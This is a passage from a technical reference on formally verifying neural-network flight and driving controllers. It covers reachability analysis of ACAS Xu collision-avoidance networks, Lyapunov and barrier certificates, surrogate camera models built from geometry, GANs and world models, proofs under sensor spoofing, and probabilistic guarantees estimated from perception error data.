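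The method divides all encounters into cells and uses a solver to find every advisory a network could give somewhere in each cell. It then computes, one second at a time, where the aircraft could go next, assuming any of those advisories could come from any point in the cell. This overestimates what can happen, so the real system is safe if the overestimate contains no near mid-air collision. When the set of reachable cells stops changing from one second to the next, the result holds for all future time.

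The analysis of VerticalCAS took 52.5 million solver queries and 5.5 hours of processor time. It proved that an aircraft would be at least 390 ft above or below a level-flying intruder when they lost horizontal separation, compared with a required minimum of 100 ft. The guarantee still held when the pilot's vertical acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², although the margin shrank to 1 ft. The proof failed at a difference of 6 ft/s².

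Verifying HorizontalCAS took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. The researchers fixed the speeds at 200 ft/s for the aircraft and 185 ft/s for the intruder, and proved that the two would stay at least 1,046 ft apart if the aircraft turned exactly as advised and the intruder flew straight. The proof failed when they allowed slightly different turn rates. After they retrained the networks to give warnings more readily, the guarantee held for deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second by either aircraft. The networks in these proofs received the intruder's position as distances ahead and to the side, which made the analysis more precise. This format would also avoid the jump in bearing that probably caused the 159-second collision.

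Bak and Tran applied their method to the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds and proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. These networks can therefore be safe at one pair of speeds and cause a collision at another.

Pilot delay caused the alternating advice described at the start of this section. When Julian and Kochenderfer let the VerticalCAS pilot respond up to three seconds late, their analysis could no longer rule out a near mid-air collision. A pilot still following an old instruction to climb could rise above the intruder, and the network would then reverse its advice. Adding a rule that blocked a second reversal restored the guarantee.

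Their method could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. In general, it offers no guarantee against an intruder at least as fast and manoeuvrable as the aircraft, since such an intruder can chase it until they collide. No collision avoidance network can prevent this, so a proof of safety against a hostile pilot must assume a limit on the other aircraft's performance.

### How errors build up in flight control

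Networks that fly an aircraft directly need closed-loop proofs too. Their commands vary continuously, so there is no short list of advisories to trace. If π is the network and f the law of motion, the aircraft's state x follows

x(t+1) = g(x(t)), where g(x) = f(x, π(x))

Forward reachability starts with a set of possible states, computes a set that contains every state the system could reach one step later, and then repeats from the new set. Exact calculation is usually impractical, so the computed sets have to be larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow at each step.

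Suppose a drone is within 1 m of its target height, and its controller corrects half of the height error e at each step. The command is u = −0.5e, so the next error is e + u = 0.5e. A simple analysis might compute the range of u separately and add it to the range of e. In the first step, e lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, so this analysis would bound the next error between −1.5 and 1.5.

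| Step | True range of the error | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| 1 | ±0.5 m | ±1.5 m |
| 2 | ±0.25 m | ±2.25 m |
| 5 | ±3 cm | ±7.6 m |
| 10 | ±1 mm | ±58 m |

The computed ranges are sound because they contain the true ones, but after ten steps they are too wide to rule out a crash from a height of 50 m. They are this wide because the analysis includes impossible combinations, such as a drone that is 1 m too high and receives a command to climb.

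The leading verifiers use linear bounds, which keep the command tied to the state within one step. A tool can still lose information between steps when it replaces the computed set with a box that gives each variable its own range. For example, if every drone below its target height is climbing and every drone above it is descending, the box also contains drones that are below the target and descending, and the tool has to account for them in the next step.

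*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) reduces this excess by analysing several steps as one problem, which is more precise but takes longer to solve. It also shortens the forward calculation by working backward from the unsafe states for the last few steps. The system is safe for the whole period if the forward set never touches the unsafe states and, where the two calculations meet, does not overlap the states that might still reach them.

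A backward calculation that proves a collision is impossible may overestimate the set of dangerous states, because it must include every state from which a collision might occur. Proving that the aircraft reaches a goal requires an underestimate, because the set may include only states from which arrival is certain under all permitted disturbances.

The researchers tested the combined method on a cart, a simplified car and the rotation of an aircraft. It was slower for the cart, which forward analysis alone could verify in at most about three seconds. For the car, it was up to seven times faster on each requirement. The aircraft model has six variables, three for orientation and three for rotation rates. Here the method sped up the safety proof by about 1.7 times but slowed the proof that the aircraft reaches its goal. Forward analysis of only ten steps took between 1.6 and 2 hours for this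 model, which does not include the aircraft's position.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Some proofs avoid computing the sets step by step. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, somewhat like stored energy. It is zero at the target state x*, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. For the drone that halves its height error, V(e) = e² works. The next value is (0.5e)² = 0.25e², so the condition holds with κ = 0.75. One check that covers all values of e replaces the growing ranges in the table, and shows that the error shrinks toward zero however long the drone flies.

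For a real controller, the condition usually holds only in some region around the target, and the aircraft must not leave that region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, combine both requirements in one formula. For every state x in a box B,

(V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) ∧ g(x) ∈ B) ∨ V(x) ≥ ρ

If V(x) is below the limit ρ, the next state must have a lower V and still be in the box. An aircraft that starts below the limit therefore stays below it and approaches the target. Because g and V together form one function of x, a verifier such as α,β-CROWN can check this condition much as it checks an open-loop property. The result holds for flights of any length.

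A barrier certificate proves that the aircraft stays in a safe region without showing that it approaches a target. It uses a function h that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. In continuous time, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive number α. If h is the distance to a geofence and α is 0.5 per second, a drone 20 m from the fence may approach it at up to 10 m/s, and a drone 2 m away at up to 1 m/s. At the fence itself, the drone may not move outward at all. A drone cannot change its speed instantly, so a practical h also has to allow for the distance it needs to stop.

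Neither function has to be unique, but finding one that works is the hard part. Researchers often train a second neural network to serve as V. A common method searches for states that violate the conditions, adds them to the training data and trains again. Another method, certified training, uses the verifier's bounds during training and adjusts the networks until those bounds are good enough to prove the conditions, rather than stopping once the sampled states satisfy them.

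### Proofs for quadrotors and similar systems

A quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane has six state variables: its horizontal and vertical position, its tilt, and the rate at which each of these changes. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, Li and colleagues report that certified training produced a model that α,β-CROWN could verify five times faster than one trained on counterexamples. The verifier competition VNN-COMP 2026 also includes a six-dimensional quadrotor benchmark. Solving one of its problems proves or refutes a condition over a given set of the model's states. What the results imply for a whole flight depends on whether the conditions together form a complete closed-loop argument.

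A quadrotor flying in three dimensions needs twelve variables to describe its position, orientation and their rates of change. If an analysis divides each variable into ten intervals, six variables give a million cells and twelve give a trillion. Some methods avoid this growth by passing a single set of states through the equations of motion and the network without dividing it so finely. According to Akinwande and colleagues, these methods handle more variables but lose precision.

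Newer methods reduce the work by using the structure of the networks. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a Lyapunov function made from a ReLU network. The function has many linear pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons that occurs. Its slope is constant within each piece, so only the motion of the aircraft or robot remains complicated. Hyperlyve finds all the pieces and checks them in parallel.

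The number of pieces can be much smaller than the number of conceivable combinations. In eight seconds, Hyperlyve found only 39,835 pieces in the tested input range of an ACAS Xu network. The worst case is still hard. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking Lyapunov functions of this kind is co-NP-complete, so finding violations is NP-complete, like the ReLU problem described earlier.

The tests with neural controllers used a pendulum and a two-joint robot arm, not a drone. For the arm, which has four state variables, training and proving a Lyapunov function took about 53 minutes. Checking the finished function took 143 seconds, whereas α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck did not finish within an hour. The proof covers joint angles up to 22.5 degrees from the resting position. The method also handled a ten-variable epidemic model, but without a neural controller.

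The small neural flight controllers described at the start of this reference are therefore only a little larger than the networks verifiers can process. The combination of many state variables and complex motion is harder to handle than the size of the network. A closed-loop proof would also need a model of how the aircraft responds.

### Wind, delay and missing physics

A proof for an ideal drone does not cover a gust of wind unless the model includes it. Engineers can add a disturbance w to the motion, so that the next state is g(x, w), and prove the condition for every w within a stated limit. Li and colleagues give a Lyapunov condition for this case:

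V(g(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

The term ψ(w) limits how much the disturbance can raise V in one step. Let ν be its largest permitted value. If the next state also stays in the box and ν ≤ κρ, an aircraft that starts with V at or below ρ never exceeds ρ, because the next value is at most

(1 − κ)ρ + ν ≤ (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ

The aircraft may no longer settle at its target, since the disturbance can keep pushing it away. The proof guarantees only that it stays in the region.

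Delay requires a different change to the model. If a command takes three steps to reach the motors, the next state depends on commands the controller issued earlier. The model must store those commands as additional variables, which makes the proof larger.

Other effects are harder to include because engineers may not know their size. A weak battery reduces thrust, a swinging load changes how the drone tilts, and air flows differently near the ground. A disturbance term can cover such effects if someone can justify a limit on them. If the limit is too small, the proof is valid for the model but not for the aircraft, and if it is too large, it may be impossible to prove that the controller meets its requirements.

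### When an attacker falsifies the state

The proofs so far assume that the controller reads the true state. An attacker who forges satellite signals or alters a sensor message can add an error a to the reading. The controller then responds to x + a, while the aircraft continues to move from x:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t) + a(t)))

This has the same form as a disturbance, with *a* in place of *w*. If the condition holds for every *a* up to a limit η, the guarantee covers an attacker who knows the network and picks the worst value at every step.

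The drone that halves its height error shows what such a guarantee means. With a false reading, its next error is

e − 0.5(e + a) = 0.5e − 0.5a

With V(e) = |e|, κ = 0.5 and ψ(a) = 0.5|a|. If the attacker can shift the reading by at most 0.2 m, then ν is 0.1 m and ν/κ is 0.2 m, so a drone that starts within 0.2 m of its target height stays within that distance. The attacker can reach this limit by always adding 0.2 m to the reading, because the drone then sinks until it is 0.2 m too low and its reading equals the target height.

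If the attacker adds 3 m to the altitude reading, the drone settles 3 m too low. The original proof that the error shrinks to zero is valid, but it assumes that the reading is correct. The controller cannot correct the error by itself because its input shows no error.

A proof that accounts for false readings takes more computation. If an attacker can alter all six variables of a quadrotor model, the verifier has to consider six more inputs. Dividing each of six inputs into four intervals gives 4,096 cells, but dividing twelve inputs the same way gives almost 17 million. Verifiers do not always have to divide every input, so the actual increase can be smaller.

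Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove HorizontalCAS safe when they allowed the intruder's measured position to be wrong by up to 5% of its distance in each direction, or 500 ft at a distance of 10,000 ft, although their paper's introduction mentions proofs that include sensor error. The network analysis took about 100 times longer with this error, or roughly two and a half years of processor time. In many cells the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, depending on the error, so the analysis could not exclude repeated reversals that end in a near mid-air collision. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily or blocking repeated ones.

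The failed proof shows that a guarantee obtained with perfect measurements can disappear when the measurements are slightly uncertain. It does not show that an attacker could cause a collision, because the method overestimates what can happen.

The limit η is an assumption about the attacker that the proof does not enforce. Ordinary satellite navigation errors may be a few metres, but forged signals can shift the reported position by kilometres. To rely on a limit of 5 m, an aircraft needs an independent way to detect or reject larger errors. If the aircraft steers by camera, a is the error of its perception network, and justifying a limit on a requires a model of the pictures the camera can take.

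## Proofs that depend on a model of the camera

In the closed-loop proofs of the previous section, the controller reads numbers such as a height error or the distance to an intruder. An aircraft that taxis by camera receives a picture instead. In the loop equation, that picture is h(s, x), where s is the true state and x stands for light, weather and everything else that affects the image. No formula for h exists, so researchers replace it with a perception surrogate g, a model that computes a picture from the state and a few extra numbers z:

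s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(g(s(t), z(t))))

The combined function u(g(s, z)) has few inputs. For the small taxiing network, it takes four numbers (two for the state and two for z) instead of 128 pixels, and the methods for ordinary closed-loop systems apply to it. The resulting proof covers the images g can generate, so it applies to the real aircraft only if these include the images the real camera takes.

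### Cameras described by geometry

For simple scenes, g can be derived from geometry. In the pinhole model, the standard idealised camera, a point X metres to the side and D metres ahead appears FX/D metres from the centre of the sensor, where F is the focal length in metres. With a focal length of 0.4 m, the edge of a runway 40 m wide appears 8 mm from the centre when the aircraft is 1,000 m away and 16 mm when it is 500 m away.

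Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, used this model to verify a neural network that lands an aircraft by camera. Their surrogate draws the two edges of a runway as lines in a 16 by 16 picture whose pixels are each 0 or 1. They wanted to write the camera as a ReLU network so that an ordinary verifier could analyse it together with the controller. But ReLU networks compute only piecewise linear functions, and division by D is not piecewise linear. They avoided the division by describing the aircraft's state in terms of where the ends of the runway's edges appear in the picture, instead of by altitude, distance and pitch.

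From these positions, the network works out which pixels each line crosses. A line crosses one side of a pixel if its two ends lie on opposite sides of that pixel side, and the two ends of the pixel side lie on opposite sides of the line. Each of these tests compares the signs of two numbers a and b, which have the same sign exactly when

|a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0

Since |a| = relu(a) + relu(−a), a few ReLU neurons can carry out the test. The geometry determines every weight, so the network needs no training. It uses 68 neurons for each pair of a pixel and a runway edge, or 34,816 for the whole picture. A picture of 640 by 480 pixels would need about 42 million neurons.

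Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that this network produces the same images as the pinhole camera. The match cannot be exact everywhere, because a pixel jumps between 0 and 1 as the aircraft moves, while the output of a ReLU network changes continuously.

The proof divided the space of image coordinates into 4,096 cubes. A model checker determined how much the controller's command could vary within a cube before the aircraft might enter an unsafe region on the approach. A neural network verifier then checked that the command stayed within that limit, which took 76 seconds per cube on average. The reported times cover 100 random cubes and the first 500. At that rate, all 4,096 would take about three and a half days. The model checker covered 20 steps, which is two seconds or 50 m of flight. The model omits image noise and wind.

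Scenes with solid objects need a different method. Mitra and colleagues describe one from Pavithra Prabhakar's group, which represents a scene as triangles, as three-dimensional design software does. The group divides the vehicle's possible positions into regions from which the camera takes exactly the same picture. The controller gives the same command throughout such a region, so one run of the network covers all of it. The number of regions makes the analysis difficult. In tests on synthetic roads, the largest scenes had up to 800 triangle edges and took about an hour to analyze. A later version groups similar pictures into "interval images" and handles larger problems.

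Geometry can also help to build the perception network. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) compute how a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or a runway marking, looks from any camera position. They use the resulting images to train a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation, with a proven limit on its error. In tests with an event camera, which records changes in brightness, the estimates relative to a traffic sign agreed with that limit.

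The guarantee holds only if the whole object is in view, positions that produce the same picture lie close together, and the black-and-white picture differs from the computed one by no more than a set amount. A separate detector and filter deal with other objects in the picture, but Santa Cruz and colleagues model these objects as extra marks that never hide the target. An attacker who covers part of a runway marking with dark tape would break the first condition.

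### Pictures drawn by a trained network

A real taxiway has skid marks, cracks and worn paint, which are hard to describe geometrically. Katz and colleagues instead trained a surrogate on pictures, using a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator produces a picture from a given state and some random numbers, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated pictures from those in the training set. The generator is trained to produce pictures that the discriminator misclassifies.

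The training set had 10,000 pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all taken along one 200 m stretch of runway. They covered positions up to 11 m from the centre line and headings up to 30 degrees from it. The generator's two random inputs account for differences between pictures taken in the same state, such as whether a painted dash is in view. Because most verifiers could not handle this generator, the researchers trained a simpler ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to copy its pictures. They then joined this copy to the taxiing controller.

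They divided the states into 16,384 cells and computed the lowest and highest steering angle that the joined network could produce in each. From these ranges they calculated where the aircraft could go. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, it comes close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

The set of pictures this result covers depends partly on a judgement. The generator's random inputs originally ranged from −1 to 1, but the first verification results showed that inputs near the ends of this range often produced flawed pictures. The researchers cut the range to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the possible pairs of values. This is reasonable if no camera would take the excluded pictures, but the proof does not establish that.

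To measure how well the generator covers the training pictures, Katz and colleagues defined a form of recall. For each training picture oᵢ, taken in state sᵢ, a solver finds the closest picture that the generator can draw:

dᵢ = min over z of ‖g(sᵢ, z) − oᵢ‖

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel changed from black to white, or that all 128 pixels changed by about 0.09. Recall is the share of training pictures for which dᵢ is below a chosen limit. The measure revealed a serious flaw in another generator, which drew the gaps between painted dashes but almost never drew the dashes.

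The calculated reachable set was much larger than necessary because the analysis computed the steering range separately from the state, which allowed impossible combinations of the two, and rounded the result up to whole cells after every step. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced both errors in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. They added the aircraft's motion to the joined network, so that each steering command stayed tied to the state that caused it. They also unrolled the loop by chaining several copies of the surrogate, controller and motion into one large network, and rounded only at the end. With two steps at a time, the final reachable set for the taxiing aircraft shrank from 661 cells to 240.

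Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder test, in which a car must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. The car starts up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s, and a network uses 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images to set the brakes 20 times a second. The researchers divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, and simulations produced crashes from 3,463 of them.

Analysing one step at a time did not prove any cell safe, even for a car that was almost stationary and 60 m from the obstacle. Each cell is 0.6 m wide. A car moving at up to 0.3 m/s covers at most 1.5 cm per step, but if it starts close enough to the edge of its cell, it crosses into the next one, and the analysis then counts the whole of that cell as reachable. After about 100 steps, the calculated positions extend to the obstacle.

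Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe and unrolling three proved 2,669, which left 3,868 undecided. When the researchers halved the control rate, the car crashed from slightly more cells, but only 7.4% of cells remained undecided. The slower controller was much easier to verify because the car moved further in each step and the rounding mattered less.

### World models

A world model is a network that learns to generate what a system would observe. In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one that generates exactly one image for each state. They left out random inputs because these have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which range of values is correct. If the range is too wide, the reachable sets grow rapidly.

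Training reduces both the difference between the drawn picture and the real one and the difference between the controller's commands for the two pictures. In a revised version of the paper, Geng and colleagues tested the method on a braking car and three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. On average, the reachable sets were between 2 and 637 times smaller than with a GAN. However, the proof does not account for changes in light or weather, because each state has only one picture.

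The first version of the paper, from December 2025, also compared runs of the surrogate with runs using the real camera model. It used the differences to derive a limit that the real system's path should stay within with a chosen probability. The revised version leaves this step to future work, and its guarantees cover only the surrogate.

In their paper on stochastic world models, from September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues bring the variation back in a form that people can interpret. The state determines the shapes in the picture, and z contains physical conditions. In the colour version of the braking test, z is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. It acts on the picture, and on an intermediate layer m, through the formula

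(1 + γ(z))m + β(z)

where γ and β are learned linear functions that rescale and shift the values in each channel. A proof over this model covers every height of the sun in the range, which is easier to judge than "every random input between −0.8 and 0.8".

The researchers trained the surrogate model on 150 runs in the driving simulator CARLA, with the sun fixed during each run. In the proof, the sun may move at every step, even from the horizon to directly overhead in 0.05 seconds. This makes the proof harder, but the proof remains sound for the surrogate.

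They also built a stronger verification procedure. It first searches each cell for crashes by simulation. If it finds none, it computes the reachable states forward, splitting the cell where the result is too loose. If forward analysis fails, it works backward from the crash states. They tested the procedure on both versions of the braking problem.

| | Grey pictures | Colour pictures |
|---|---|---|
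| Surrogate | GAN from Cai and colleagues | World model with the sun's height |
| Cells proved safe | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells with a crash | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Cells undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| Computing time (GPU-hours) | 1,043 | 550 |

The grey version is now solved for every cell, including the 38% that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. All but one of those cells turned out to be safe, so the earlier method was too imprecise to recognise them as safe. In the colour version, the procedure has decided over 80% of cells, and nearly all of the rest are still to be analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

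A decided cell can be unsafe, and about a third of all cells contain a starting state that leads to a crash. Many of these crashes are unavoidable. At full braking, the model car slows at about 7.9 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s.

The colour result also uses a simpler perception network than the original test. The original network relies on attention, a mechanism common in recent image networks, for which verifiers still lack efficient bounds. In ten GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only ten with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was larger, and its average error in distance was less than half the simpler network's.

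### Whether the proof carries over to the real camera

Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely each surrogate reproduces simulator pictures. The pixel error below is the root mean square difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark, and equals 1 for identical pictures.

| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
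|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN, simplified for verification | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models are more accurate in every case, even though the taxiing GAN was trained on the test pictures. For taxiing, however, the researchers measured only picture quality and did not verify the aircraft with the new model. The complete proof for grey braking pictures uses the surrogate with the lowest structural similarity in the table, a GAN that reproduces the average brightness of the road scene but loses most of its structure.

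A proof about a surrogate would carry over to the real system if, for every state s and every condition x, some permitted z made g(s, z) equal to h(s, x). The real system could then do nothing that the surrogate system could not. No learned surrogate is that exact, but a weaker condition would be enough:

for every s and x there is a z such that |g(s, z) − h(s, x)| ≤ ε in every pixel

If the verifier also let each pixel of the drawn picture change by up to ε, its proof would cover the real camera. The obstacle is finding an ε that holds for all states and conditions, because a fidelity score is an average over a sample. Suppose a surrogate draws 999 of 1,000 test pictures perfectly but swaps black and white in every pixel of the last one. Its pixel error is √(1/1000), or about 0.032, the same as the best taxiing model's, but that one picture might cause the aircraft to leave the runway.

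Small errors can matter too. In the attack on the small taxiing network described earlier, Julian and colleagues drove the aircraft off the taxiway by changing each pixel by at most 0.035. The average error of the taxiing GAN is larger than that, and the error of the best world model is only slightly smaller. Julian and colleagues chose their changes to do the most harm, so errors of this size do not make the surrogates useless. Akinwande and colleagues also scored the GAN at a single central value of z, and the generator may produce closer images at other values. But the score does not distinguish a harmless error from one that turns the aircraft the wrong way.

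Geng and colleagues confirmed that a surrogate can draw less accurate pictures and still give more accurate control. In a task where a car must climb a hill, they trained one surrogate on pictures alone and another on pictures and commands. The second drew slightly worse pictures, but its average error in the controller's command was 0.018, compared with 0.248 for the first. When they gave the commands much more weight, the squared picture error grew to about six times its original value, while the car's path stayed almost exactly right. As they point out, such a surrogate fits the controller rather than the camera. Engineers would therefore have to check the surrogate again after retraining the controller.

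All of these scores compare surrogates with a simulator, which itself differs from a real camera with its dirt, glare and worn lens. Mitra and colleagues note that labelled pictures are easy to obtain in simulation but expensive in the real world, and that a simulator may not reflect the place where the system will operate. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces.

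Failures found using a model of the camera are easier to test outside the model than proofs are. When a verifier finds a crash, it gives the starting state and the conditions that lead to it, and engineers can try to recreate them in a detailed simulator or on a closed runway. A proof that no crash exists gives them no single case to recreate. Akinwande and colleagues cite earlier work in which failures found in world models also occurred in real systems.

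### Pictures an attacker makes

A surrogate trained on ordinary scenes leaves out most attacks. A GAN does so by design, because the discriminator penalises the generator for pictures that do not resemble the training set. Suppose someone lays a white strip along the taxiway, 2 m to the left of the centre line. If no training picture contains such a strip, nothing in training pushes the generator to draw one. The proof then does not cover the aircraft's response to the strip, so it might succeed in 'proving' that the aircraft stays on the runway even if the strip would lead it off. Measuring recall does not reveal this gap, since recall measures only whether the generator can reproduce the training pictures.

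The same gap affects accidental hazards. Katz and colleagues left other weather conditions and times of day to future work. A surrogate like theirs would therefore lack the afternoon shadow that caused TaxiNet to fail, unless the training pictures happened to include that shadow.

Engineers can add a specific attack to the surrogate. For the white strip, they could add four inputs for its position, angle, width and brightness, and a verifier could then consider every strip within the chosen ranges. This suits geometric surrogates especially well because they already draw lines. The proof would still not cover two strips or a bent strip.

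If an intruder alters the picture inside the aircraft's computer, the controller receives g(s, z) + δ, where δ contains a separate change for each pixel. This raises the number of inputs from four to 132 for the small taxiing network and adds 3,072 inputs for the colour braking pictures. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their surrogate with such pixel changes but did not attempt it.

Mitra and colleagues describe another method, which starts from a model of perfect sensing and adds two kinds of noise learned from recorded data. A generative model produces ordinary noise, such as blur. A trained classifier predicts which measurements to disturb with "adversarial" noise, such as laser-scanner beams that reflect away from the sensor. Its developers applied the method to a small racing car, among other examples. The guarantee is meaningful only if the learned noise matches real conditions,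 and an attacker can produce disturbances that the recordings do not contain.

A proof that uses a surrogate with physical inputs covers an attacker who can only choose when to act. For example, a proof for every height of the sun from 0 to 90 degrees includes the worst moment of the day, to the extent that the surrogate renders the light correctly. It does not cover an attacker who shines a lamp into the lens, because a lamp can brighten one part of the image and leave the rest dark, which no height of the sun in the model does.

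## Guarantees estimated from perception data

The taxiing aircraft's controller receives only two numbers from the perception network, so engineers don't need a camera model that reproduces whole pictures. They can instead measure how far the network's estimates are from the truth and replace the camera and network with a summary of those errors. The resulting model is small enough for a proof, but the proof depends on the accuracy of the summary, which comes from a sample of pictures.

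### From error counts to a Markov model

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied this idea to TaxiNet using 11,108 labelled pictures. They divided the aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three, and counted how often the network assigned a picture of each true class to each estimated class. Such a table of counts is a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading:

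| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by the total of its row gives a probability. The network recognised a left heading in 95.7% of cases but a right heading in only 51.6%, possibly because of the camera's position.

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. At each step, the model draws a random estimate of the aircraft's true state, the controller chooses to go straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm then computes how likely the aircraft is to get more than 8 m from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

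The first two steps can be calculated by hand. An aircraft that starts on the line and points straight ahead turns right with probability 0.27, mostly because the network often mistakes a straight heading for a left one. In this coarse model, a second right turn would exceed the heading limit, and its probability from the new position is 0.037. Other paths add almost nothing, so the probability that the modelled aircraft breaks the limit within two decisions is about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such paths, and took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. The model's size depends on the number of output classes, not on the size of the network.

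The counts come from a sample, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure, at levels from 95% to 99%. This was much slower, and the tool could handle at most four steps in two hours. To get that far, they left out every error that never occurred in the data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. Such errors are still possible. If the 2,101 pictures of left headings were independent, an error rate of up to about 1 in 700 would be consistent with seeing no such error, at 95% confidence. In a three-step test, including these errors barely changed the interval.

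Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build the uncertainty into the model itself. They give each transition a range of probabilities, and the model checker assumes the worst value in every range. The result is a guarantee with two levels:

Pr[ Pr(a run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability concerns what happens in a run, and the outer one concerns whether the data represented the system correctly. In a test of the method, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. In one case, the model checker guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs, although the agent succeeded in every run of four test sets under the same conditions. Much of the gap probably comes from dividing the area into tiles and assuming the worst case within each. The outer probability, the chance that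 all the ranges are correct at once, can be well below 1 − α because the published algorithm allows for the number of possible estimates in each tile but not for the number of tiles.

### When errors come in runs

Păsăreanu and colleagues' Markov chain draws a new estimate at every step and treats its error as independent of earlier errors, but consecutive pictures share the same light, shadows and dirt on the lens.

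Suppose a network is right in 99% of frames, a taxi run lasts 100 frames, and the aircraft leaves the runway only after three wrong frames in a row. If errors are independent, three given frames are all wrong with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. A series of three can start at any of the first 98 frames, so the risk per taxi run is about 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that errors come in bursts of ten frames, for instance whenever a shadow crosses the picture. If a burst begins about once every 1,000 frames, the network is still right in 99% of frames. But each burst causes a failure, and a run of 100 frames has about a 10% chance of containing one, so the risk is 1,000 times higher at the same accuracy.

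The closed loop can make this worse, because an error changes where the aircraft takes its next picture. If the 99% applies only near the centre line, and the first error moves the aircraft to a place where the network keeps making errors, the aircraft fails whenever an error occurs in the first 98 frames. The probability of that is

1 − 0.99⁹⁸ ≈ 63%

The TaxiNet model partly accounts for this last effect because it has separate probabilities for each position. The network classified the aircraft's position correctly in 84% of pictures from the centre line but only 25% of those from the far left. The model does not account for a shadow that lasts several frames. Engineers could add the shadow as another state with its own confusion matrix, but they would need recordings of whole taxi runs to estimate how long shadows last.

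Păsăreanu and colleagues make the same assumption when they add a check that rejects suspicious pictures. The check rejected 17.9% of the pictures in the data set. The aircraft takes another picture after each rejection and gives up after ten in a row. If the rejections were independent, ten in a row would have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But ten pictures taken in quick succession from the same place are almost identical, so a check that rejects the first would probably reject the rest.

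### Measured conformance and proved correctness

A perception contract is a relation M that defines which state estimates are permitted for each true state. Using one avoids probabilities in the proof. The contract requires conformance, meaning that the network's estimates satisfy M in the chosen states and conditions, and correctness, meaning that the aircraft is safe whenever the estimates satisfy M. Engineers can prove correctness with the methods for ordinary closed-loop systems, but they can only measure conformance. A contract that allows large errors is easy for the network to meet but may be too loose to prove the aircraft safe.

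*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses contracts to find the lighting conditions in which an aircraft can land using a camera. The simulated aircraft approaches from about 2.3 km away at 10 m/s and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation converts these into the aircraft's position and orientation. The researchers varied the brightness of the surroundings from 0.2 to 1.2 in the simulator's units, and the angle of the sun from about −6 to 34 degrees.

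Their algorithm samples states and lighting conditions, and fits a function that predicts the network's typical estimate in each state. It sets a margin around this prediction wide enough to contain a chosen share of the sampled estimates. It then computes everywhere the aircraft could go if its estimates stayed within the margin. If the aircraft could leave the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller sets, removes the lighting conditions with the worst errors and tries again.

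The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a share p̂ of n independent samples satisfies the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For a gap of 1% and δ = 0.1%, the inequality requires about 34,500 samples, and Li and colleagues used 40,000. It assumes that the contract was fixed before the samples were drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to those samples. The bound is therefore slightly optimistic unless the contract is tested on new samples.

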